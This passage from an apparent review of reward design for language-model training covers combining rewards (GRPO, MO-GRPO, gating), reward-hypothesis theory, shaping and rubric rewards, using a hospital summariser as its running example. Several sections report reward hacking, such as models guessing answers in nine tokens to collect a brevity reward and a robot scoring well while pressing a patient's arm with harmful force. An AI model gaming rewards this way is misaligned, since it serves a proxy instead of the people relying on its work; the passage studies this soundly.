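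When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can mean that neither score changes much. In another experiment, one reward came from a reward model that favours long answers and the other favoured answers close to the reference's length. Training a Qwen model with MO-GRPO moved the first reward only from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. Ordinary GRPO raised the first to 5.81 and lowered the second to 0.36. The researchers consider MO-GRPO's small changes the right outcome, but that depends on how much a designer values each reward. They acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one quality matters more or one reward is less reliable.

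Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reached nearly the same method by different reasoning. They point out that normalising the sum of the rewards discards information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two outputs, one of which earns neither. GRPO gives the other output a multiplier of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. Designers can then weight the normalised values, as *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) does for a system that searches for information.

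### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

A sum can also fail when both rewards are sensible and have the same scale. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues analyse a hard primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, combined with an easy auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer. Each reward is 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three kinds of response: one that favours the auxiliary reward and always earns it, one that favours the primary reward and usually earns it, and one that earns nothing.

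Two probabilities describe the task. The compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that a primary-favouring response earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a primary-favouring response earns the primary reward with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$.

| Response | Primary reward | Auxiliary reward | Expected sum |
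|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Primary-favouring | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

When correctness is the primary reward and brevity an auxiliary one, training can favour short wrong answers over long correct ones, because a model can earn the brevity reward more reliably. In one simulation, 45 per cent of responses initially favoured the primary reward and 5 per cent favoured the auxiliary reward. Training at first increased the share favouring the primary reward, but after about 10,000 updates more than 99 per cent of responses favoured the auxiliary one.

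Li and colleagues prove that training ends this way from any starting point, even one close to the primary-favouring response. The theorem requires a combined reward that is symmetric in the two rewards, never falls when one of them rises, and is higher for one success than for none. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be below 1, and every kind of response must have some probability at the start. The proof uses the average GRPO update, which leaves out sampling noise, for a policy with only three options and no KL penalty. The theorem also doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which ended at the auxiliary-favouring response in the example above but stayed at the primary-favouring one when $\eta$ was 0.2.

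Whether this outcome is a failure depends on the true objective. If brevity matters as much as correctness, the response scoring 1.10 is better than the one scoring 1.01, and training has produced the right result. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the auxiliary-favouring response scores 0.19 and the primary-favouring one 0.83. A designer with those values should have used them as weights, which would have ranked the two responses correctly in this example.

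On harder problems, GRPO can cancel the effect of the reward weights. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers, two of them short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answers get multipliers of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A weight of 0.001 gives the same multipliers. In simulations with $\rho = 0.3$, $\eta = 0$ and a start that favoured the auxiliary reward, training still led to the auxiliary-favouring response when the auxiliary reward's weight was a thousandth of the primary reward's.

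### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only when the output also earns the primary one. With primary reward $R_P$, auxiliary reward $R_A$ and a positive constant $\lambda$, the combined reward is

$$R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a short correct answer gets a reward of 1, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0. In the example, the expected reward is now 0.10 for the auxiliary-favouring response and about 0.51 for the primary-favouring one. The researchers prove that, under this reward, their simplified model ends at the primary-favouring response for any positive $\lambda$ if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

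They tested this on math problems with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The auxiliary reward was 1 for responses shorter than 200 tokens. The first column of results gives the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
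| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Target for brevity | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With four of the rewards, the model stopped working through problems and guessed the answer in about nine tokens. Gating kept most of the accuracy and cut the length by 44 per cent compared with training on correctness alone.

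The method with a target adapts Moskovitz and colleagues' approach. It required half of the responses to be short, and its weight on brevity fell to zero soon after the model met that target. The model still didn't recover, probably because it no longer produced the long solutions from which it could have relearned. This adaptation kept correctness as the main reward and didn't use preliminary runs to set targets, so it doesn't fully test the original method.

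A second experiment used an auxiliary reward for negative answers, which are correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.616, close to its score with correctness alone. The same weights reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.040, so weights that work for one model can fail for another. The weaker of the two KL penalties tested didn't prevent the collapse, and the stronger one prevented learning.

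Gating also preserved accuracy when the task was to write programs and the auxiliary reward was for speed. All of these experiments used mathematics or code, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

Liu and colleagues also recommend gating when one reward is much easier than another, because they found that giving the harder reward a larger weight often failed. But their separate normalisation improved both accuracy and length control in mathematics, whereas MO-GRPO collapsed in the experiments above. Differences between the tasks may explain these results. Li and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, and their starting model solved few problems within that limit, so guessing was an unusually effective way to get reward.

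### Would gating work for summaries?

A summarization model can quickly learn to write less or use new phrases, but covering an article accurately is harder. If the model is trained on the sum of rewards for these qualities, it may improve the easy ones first and keep improving them at the expense of accurate coverage.

But a collapse as complete as the one in mathematics seems less likely. Summarisers usually start fairly competent, and in Li and colleagues' simulations with $\eta = 0$, any smaller weight on the auxiliary reward was safe once $\rho$ reached 0.75. Rewards for summaries also usually vary by degrees, so weak summaries in the same group still differ on the main reward and the weights keep some effect. Some summed rewards have worked, including the mixture of support, rubric coverage and relevance that improved both support and coverage in long answers.

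The larger problem for gating is that no reward reliably tests whether a summary is good. Suppose a designer rewards coverage only when Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier accepts a summary. At the error rates they found after training, more than a third of all summaries would pass the gate with unsupported statements and receive the full reward for coverage. The gate can also reject good summaries, since automatic checkers reject some true statements.

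Gating on a continuous score also requires a threshold. If the threshold for support is 0.90, a summary that scores 0.89 gets no reward for excellent coverage, while one that scores 0.91 gets the full reward, even though the difference between them may be noise.

The designer also has to decide which reward should control the gate. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least from its starting point, because they expect exploiting a reward to produce unusual text. They chose correctness this way in all their experiments. This test could mislead for summaries, because a model that already copies heavily could satisfy a support reward by copying a little more, which would move it very little but might not make its summaries more useful. The researchers warn that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective, and their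 method assumes that one reward should take priority over the others.

### What the weights mean

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. Suppose one summary scores 0.95 for support and 0.60 for coverage, and another scores 0.90 and 0.75. The second has the higher weighted sum if support has less than three times the weight of coverage, and the lower one if it has more. A doctor reading a patient's history might choose the first summary, and someone skimming the news might choose the second.

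No method of scaling can settle how much of one reward to trade for another, because that depends on the reader, not just the scores. Normalisation makes the trade-off depend on how much the model's outputs vary. With targets, the designer decides how much of each reward is enough, and the weights then depend on how hard the targets are to reach. Gating is the most extreme method, since no amount of coverage can make up for failing the test of support. That may be right for a medical summary, where a false statement could harm someone, but too strict for a list of suggested headlines that an editor will check.

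## Does the theory of rewards determine which reward a task needs?

No theorem determines which reward a task needs from a description of the task. Theorists have worked out when a reward can express a task, which rewards are interchangeable, and how to compare candidate rewards for a particular learner. But all of these results assume that the designer already knows which outcomes are better, which is the hard part of choosing a reward for text generation.

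### When can a single number express a goal?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible history of what happens. A policy that writes summary A 55 per cent of the time and summary C 45 per cent of the time is a lottery. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

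- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same share of a third option doesn't change which of them the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

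The first four axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history has a score and that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average score. For example, suppose three summaries, A, B and C, are ranked from best to worst, with A scoring 1 and C scoring 0. B scores 0.6 if the designer is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. The score means nothing beyond that preference, and Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this is true of rewards in general, so a reward of 7 means nothing until it stands for a preference.

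The fifth axiom allows the designer to split a history's score $u$ into rewards for single steps. If $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r$ is a Markov reward, which depends only on what has just happened. Without the fifth axiom, a step's reward can still be the change in score it produces, but calculating that change may require the whole history.

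### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference among policies, and an order of preference among histories. It proves that under each meaning, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to cross a grid in any direction without turning. If the agent's state records only its position, the reward for a move can't depend on the direction of the previous move.

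The same problem arises with spelling. Suppose a program writes two words, each with a British and an American spelling, and the designer will accept either style if both words match. A reward scores each word without looking at the other, giving the British spellings $b_1$ and $b_2$ and the American ones $a_1$ and $a_2$. Then

$$(b_1 + b_2) + (a_1 + a_2) = (b_1 + a_2) + (a_1 + b_2).$$

The two consistent texts together earn as much as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent texts can't each earn more than either inconsistent one. Abel and colleagues' simplest example has the same structure, with two states, two actions in each, and an agent that must choose a different action in each state.

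They also designed an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. For each acceptable policy, it calculates how often the policy visits each state, counting later visits less. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. The algorithm looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value, and that make this value higher by a margin $\epsilon$ than the value of any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is zero, no reward works. When they ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, it found some tasks that no reward could express under nearly every setting.

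Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied more specific goals, in which a designer ranks policies by their average scores on several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. It therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the worst average, giving one reward absolute priority over the others, or maximising one average once another reaches a target, as Moskovitz and colleagues' method does.

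Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can produce these curved totals if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and the comparison covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, are also hard to express with Markov rewards.

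### How much of this applies to text?

Most of these limits disappear when the reward applies to a whole text. A text generator's state is everything it has written so far, and different beginnings never lead to the same state. The possible texts therefore form a tree, with each finished text at the end of its own branch. The designer can give the entire reward when the text is finished, using any function of the text. In the spelling example, the reward can be 1 if the two words match and 0 if they don't.

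Skalse and Abate note that their result on risk doesn't apply to trees if only the possible histories count. They consider this exception unhelpful because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But the designer of a text generator has that knowledge, since adding a word to a text always has the same effect. A designer who knows the environment can also express goals about what an agent could do.

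The result on several objectives is also less restrictive for text, because it applies only to rankings based on averages. A reward for a whole summary can combine that summary's scores in any way. For example, it can favor balance by using the lower of the support and coverage scores.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises another objection from biology, arguing that some of an animal's drives set minimum criteria, which violate the independence axiom. The paper accepts that having many drives doesn't in itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into one number. For text, it is easy to use a reward of 0 or 1 to express a minimum that every summary must meet, but not a minimum for the average summary.

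The limits still matter when a reward scores parts of a text separately. Chen and Bansal's system received a ROUGE score for each sentence, but whether a sentence is redundant depends on the other sentences.

They also matter when the designer cares about the whole range of texts that a model produces. Suppose headlines A and B are equally good, and a designer wants the model to write each half the time. If the model writes A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

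$$p\,r(A) + (1-p)\,r(B).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it can't have a peak at one half. If A and B earn the same reward, always writing A is as good as any mixture. If they earn different rewards, the best policy always writes the one that earns more. The designer prefers a mixture of two equally good headlines to either one alone, which violates independence.

Quotas can violate independence too, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Suppose a designer wants as much coverage as possible with an average length of no more than 60 words. The designer prefers a policy that always writes 60-word summaries with a coverage of 0.5 to one that always writes 80-word summaries with a coverage of 0.9, because the second exceeds the limit. If each policy instead writes a 40-word summary with a coverage of 0.4 half the time, both meet the limit, and the designer's preference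 reverses because the policy with the 80-word summaries has the higher average coverage, at 0.65 to 0.45.

Designers can often work around these limits. If the model writes ten headlines at once, a reward can count how many are different, which makes diversity a property of a single output. The usual KL penalty can also express preferences that a fixed reward can't, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the text. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and both earn the same reward, the penalty makes the even mixture the single best policy.

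A harder problem is that a group's preferences may not correspond to any set of scores. Suppose three readers rank three summaries as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority implies a difference in score of about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but for any scores

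$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

When readers' combined preferences among three summaries form a cycle, the best a reward model can do is give all three the same score, although every reader has a clear favourite. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that making a reward model better at telling responses apart can expose such cycles. A model that is worse at telling them apart may avoid the cycle by treating the responses as identical, but it then misses real differences.

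A suitable reward may exist but be impossible to write down. In theory, a list of scores for all $10^{40}$ ten-word texts would be a good reward function, but it would be too long to write.

### Different rewards, same best policy

A task never has only one suitable reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ to each text's total changes a policy's expected reward from $J$ to $aJ + b$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

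Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can also add certain rewards for single steps without changing the best policy. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is now a constant discount on later rewards. This is potential-based shaping. When a model writes a text in $T$ steps without discounting, so that $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards come to

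$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all finished texts have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every summary of an article, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces a similar result to a 1975 paper by Porteus.

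Suppose the potential of an unfinished summary is its coverage so far, which is 0 at the start, 0.3 after one sentence and 0.5 after two. The added rewards are 0.3 for the first sentence, 0.2 for the second, and −0.5 when the model stops. They add up to zero, but they give the model earlier feedback on which sentence helped. If the designer forgets the final −0.5, the model trains on a different objective, with an extra reward for coverage.

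Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how much reward to expect.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward can alter the best policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potential-based shaping, the bicycle would have lost the reward it gained by riding towards the goal when it rode away again.

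In language-model training, even rescaling the reward $r$ can change the best policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### What can examples reveal about a reward?

Examples of good behaviour can't identify a unique reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards may fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. A journalist's summary might be the best possible text under a reward for accuracy, a reward for brevity, or a reward of 1 for that exact summary and 0 for everything else. The last of these fits the journalist's choice perfectly but gives all other summaries the same score, so it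 can't be used to compare them. ROUGE provides a way to compare them, but it relies on the assumption that summaries closer to the reference in wording are better, which can't be confirmed from the reference alone.

Comparisons provide more information, but a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the summaries. Two rewards can put summaries in the same order and still rank policies differently, as happened with the hackable proxy that ranked three summaries correctly. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps between scores from how often judges choose each summary, so the scores depend on the model's assumptions about how judges are inconsistent.

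As Skalse and colleagues note, this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. In text generation they often lead to different results, because training rarely reaches the best possible policy. Two rewards that agree on the best summary can still train a model to write different imperfect ones.

### The best reward for training may not be the true objective

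A reward can define a task, but it can also guide a learner towards success, and these two jobs may require different rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for the second job. Suppose a learner trains on reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment and produces a history $h_r$, and a fitness function $F$ measures how successful that history is. The optimal reward is

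$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big].$$

The reward a task needs depends on the learner as well as the goal. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) presents the problem as designing rewards for agents with limited abilities.

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness measure did not include. Every reward that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made avoiding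 thirst so attractive that the animal ate too little.

In another experiment, the animal had to open boxes to find food, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded the animal for opening boxes, so it had already learned how to get food by the time food appeared. An animal rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that, with a limited training budget, training on a proxy reward model sometimes improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Different language models also did best with different reward models. This is because a policy learns slowly when its outputs all get similar rewards, even if those rewards are accurate. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for an excellent summary and 0 for any other, and a weak model writes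 an excellent one once in a thousand attempts. With eight summaries per article, more than 99 per cent of GRPO's groups would contain only zeros, and the model would learn nothing from them. It would learn more at first from a cruder reward that gives partial credit, though that reward's errors would matter more as the model improved.

### What the designer has to supply

None of these results supplies the true objective. The table shows what each one needs from the designer and what it provides in return.

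| Result | What the designer supplies | What the designer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling and colleagues | Consistent preferences between lotteries | A reward, unique except for its scale |
| Abel and colleagues | The acceptable policies, or an order of preference | A Markov reward, or proof that none exists |
| Ng and colleagues | A correct reward | Other rewards with the same best policy |
| Singh and colleagues | A measure of success, a learner and its environments | The best reward for training that learner |

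Defenders of the theory can reply that this is already very useful, because people find it much easier to state preferences than to write reward functions. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms. Singh and colleagues intended their framework to explain both what makes a reward good and how to derive one.

A few consistent judgments can also determine a complete reward. Suppose a designer wants a weighted sum of support and coverage, and judges that a loss of 0.05 in support exactly offsets a gain of 0.15 in coverage. If the weights sum to 1, they must be 0.75 and 0.25. That judgment therefore determines how the reward ranks every other pair of summaries. If the designer later disagrees with one of those rankings, either a judgment was wrong or the formula leaves something out.

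This reply describes a useful way to set weights, but the designer still had to make the judgement that fixed them and decide to score support and coverage. Consistent answers about those two qualities don't reveal whether the reward omits a third, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how badly optimisation can damage an omitted quality.

Singh and colleagues' approach has a similar limit. They could test thousands of rewards because they had chosen the fitness function themselves and a computer could calculate it. For a summary, fitness would be how much it helps its readers, and the designer would have to find a way to measure that before searching for the best reward.

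## How can designers decide which qualities to reward?

Designers can define what makes a text good, work out what readers will do with it, correct faults as they appear, or list criteria. All four approaches leave important choices to the designer, and so far none has reliably produced a reward that is safe to maximise. Roy (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that no universal solution exists and that designers have to choose tools to suit each application. Designers therefore need tests to identify bad rewards early.

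Suppose a hospital wants a model to condense each patient's record into one page for the doctor who takes over the case.

### Starting from a definition of a good summary

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, tried to define which content deserves a place in a summary. The theory divides a text into semantic units, which are single pieces of information such as "the patient has diabetes", and gives each unit a probability, for example its share of the text. Let $P_S$ be these probabilities for the summary, $P_D$ for the source and $P_K$ for what the reader already knows. Leaving out a constant, the three basic quantities are

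$$\text{Red} = \sum_i P_S(i)\log P_S(i), \quad \text{Rel} = \sum_i P_S(i)\log P_D(i), \quad \text{Inf} = -\sum_i P_S(i)\log P_K(i).$$

Redundancy is lowest when the summary gives every unit equal space. Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on units that are frequent in the source, and informativeness is high when it concentrates on units the reader doesn't know. A summary's score is $-\text{Red} + \alpha\,\text{Rel} + \beta\,\text{Inf}$.

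Peyrard derived this score from four requirements. The first two are that if two units are equally frequent in the source, the one less familiar to the reader matters more, and if they are equally familiar, the more frequent one matters more. The other two are that the information measures are additive and that the importance weights sum to 1. Together, these requirements imply that if unit $i$ has probability $d_i$ in the source and $k_i$ in the reader's knowledge, its importance must be proportional to $d_i^{\alpha}/k_i^{\beta}$. The best summary divides its space in these proportions.

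The table applies the formula, with $\alpha = 1$, to an invented record with three units, for a doctor who has treated the patient for years.

| Unit | Share of record | Doctor's prior knowledge | Importance, $\beta = 1$ | Importance, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing diabetes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Low potassium | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Rash after penicillin | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

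If all three facts are equally new to a doctor, each fact's importance equals its share of the record, so diabetes comes first. The right summary of the same record therefore depends on the reader and on $\beta$. Peyrard acknowledges that the units, the reader's knowledge and the two weights are free choices.

A designer can produce any priorities through the choice of $K$ alone. Setting $k_i$ proportional to $(d_i^{\alpha}/t_i)^{1/\beta}$ gives the units importance weights $t_i$. The formula also has no term for harm, so a severe allergy that appears once in a long record gets little weight unless the designer adjusts $K$ to raise it.

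Peyrard tested the theory with words as units and both weights set to 1, using summaries from two competitions. On ordinary summaries, the score had a Kendall correlation of 0.294 with human ratings of content, compared with 0.225 for the best rival method. On summaries for readers who had already seen earlier articles, the correlation was 0.211, barely above the 0.205 of a method from 1969. The first result is weak evidence about the model of the reader, because $K$ was uniform over the source's words, which made informativeness the same for every summary that used only those words.

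### Starting from what readers do with the text

A designer can instead list the decisions that a reader will make and check whether the summary supports them. The doctor taking over a case has to decide what to prescribe, which tests to order and whether to call a specialist. To make these decisions, the doctor needs to know about allergies, current doses and pending test results. The summary succeeds if doctors who see only the summary decide as well as doctors who see the whole record.

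Testing how well people can use a summary can reveal differences that ROUGE misses, as Narayan and colleagues' questions did. For a medical summary, though, the questions should come from the doctor's work rather than from reference summaries, because reference summaries would limit the test to what their writers included.

The designer still has to decide how bad each mistake is. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, one kind of summary leads to two missed allergies and 30 unnecessary repeat tests, while another leads to one missed allergy and 60 repeat tests. The second is better only if a missed allergy is worse than 30 repeat tests.

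Doctors can't make decisions from every summary a model writes in training. A program that answers questions from the summary could replace them at less expense, but it can guess answers that the summary doesn't contain. Real readers' decisions are therefore more practical as a test of a reward than as the reward itself.

### Correcting faults as they appear

In practice, many designers guess a reward, train a model, look for faults and revise the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars had, by their own accounts, all chosen their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 experts surveyed had also used this method.

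Booth and colleagues then tested whether a reward tuned this way suits only the learning algorithm used to tune it. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which has to drink before it can eat, and again measured success by the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers ranked 5,196 such rewards by how well the animal did, changed one setting of the learning algorithm, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with Kendall correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, the animal spent about 232,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 steps under another.

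They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this task. Of these, 53 per cent chose a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and chosen one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one standard algorithm. This comparison across algorithms is a demanding test, since participants were tuning for only one.

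The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave the animal a reward of 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. A designer who rewards a summariser for every correct claim makes a similar mistake, because the model can earn more reward by padding the summary.

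The study used only one small grid, but tuned rewards can also fail to transfer in text generation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reward weights that preserved a larger model's accuracy in mathematics ruined a smaller model's accuracy.

Language models can now run the whole cycle of writing a reward, training with it and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Of 30 variations on the procedure, only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. This would be a serious weakness if the reward lacked a necessary term.

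Some policies also scored highly despite behaving badly. Nine walking or crawling policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who rated them found all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Designers who adjust rewards by trial and error can correct only the faults that somebody notices, and they may miss excessive force because it is hard to see in a video.

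### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and as weak evidence about what they want in others.

Their program first works out how an agent would behave under the written reward $\tilde{w}$ in the situations the designer considered. It then asks how good this behaviour would be if some other reward $w$ were the true one. In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time a robot spends on grass. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average of these features under the written reward, the probability that $w$ is the true reward is

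$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $\beta$ represents how skilled the researchers assume the designer is, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the program receives the written reward. $Z(w)$ prevents a bias toward rewards under which every behaviour scores highly. In a new situation, the program samples likely rewards and chooses the action whose lowest score under those rewards is highest.

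The researchers simulated a robot crossing a grid of grass and dirt. Its reward did not account for lava, which appeared only in the test maps. A robot that optimized the reward as written often drove into the lava, while one that used the inference mostly avoided it. The method worked less well when the robot relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

Suppose the designer of the medical summariser looked only at records with a single medication list, but some later records contain two lists that disagree. One possible reward ignores such conflicts, and another heavily penalises hiding them. Both would have produced the same summaries of the earlier records, so both remain plausible. If picking one list earns 1 under the first reward and −5 under the second, and reporting both lists earns 0.9 under either, a cautious system reports both.

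Booth and colleagues' results support the premise of this method. Their participants' rewards were valid 83 per cent of the time when food and water were close together, but only 47 per cent when they were far apart. The method is hard to apply to language models because it requires a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and a way to work out how the agent would behave under each. It also makes agents cautious, which can lead them to avoid good options that are unfamiliar.

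A designer can use the same idea without the inference by looking for situations likely to expose a bad reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for these situations so that the designer can revise the reward. With simulated designers, this worked better than choosing situations at random or by difficulty. In one such situation, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road. Likewise, the longest and most complicated medical records may not be the ones that expose a bad reward.

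### Writing the criteria out

Rubrics divide quality into separate checks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, guided by a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives the most weight to using the formula and to stating the safer dose, and slightly less to explaining why the dose is lower.

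A second language model judges the answers. In one version, it checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall has a weight of 0.9. In the other version, the judge uses the rubric to give a single overall rating.

The second version did better overall. The table compares its results with those of ratings given without a rubric. Both were tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each reward.

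| Basis for the judge's rating | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric written without a reference answer barely beat a rating that used one, so the gains depended heavily on having good reference answers. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

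### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

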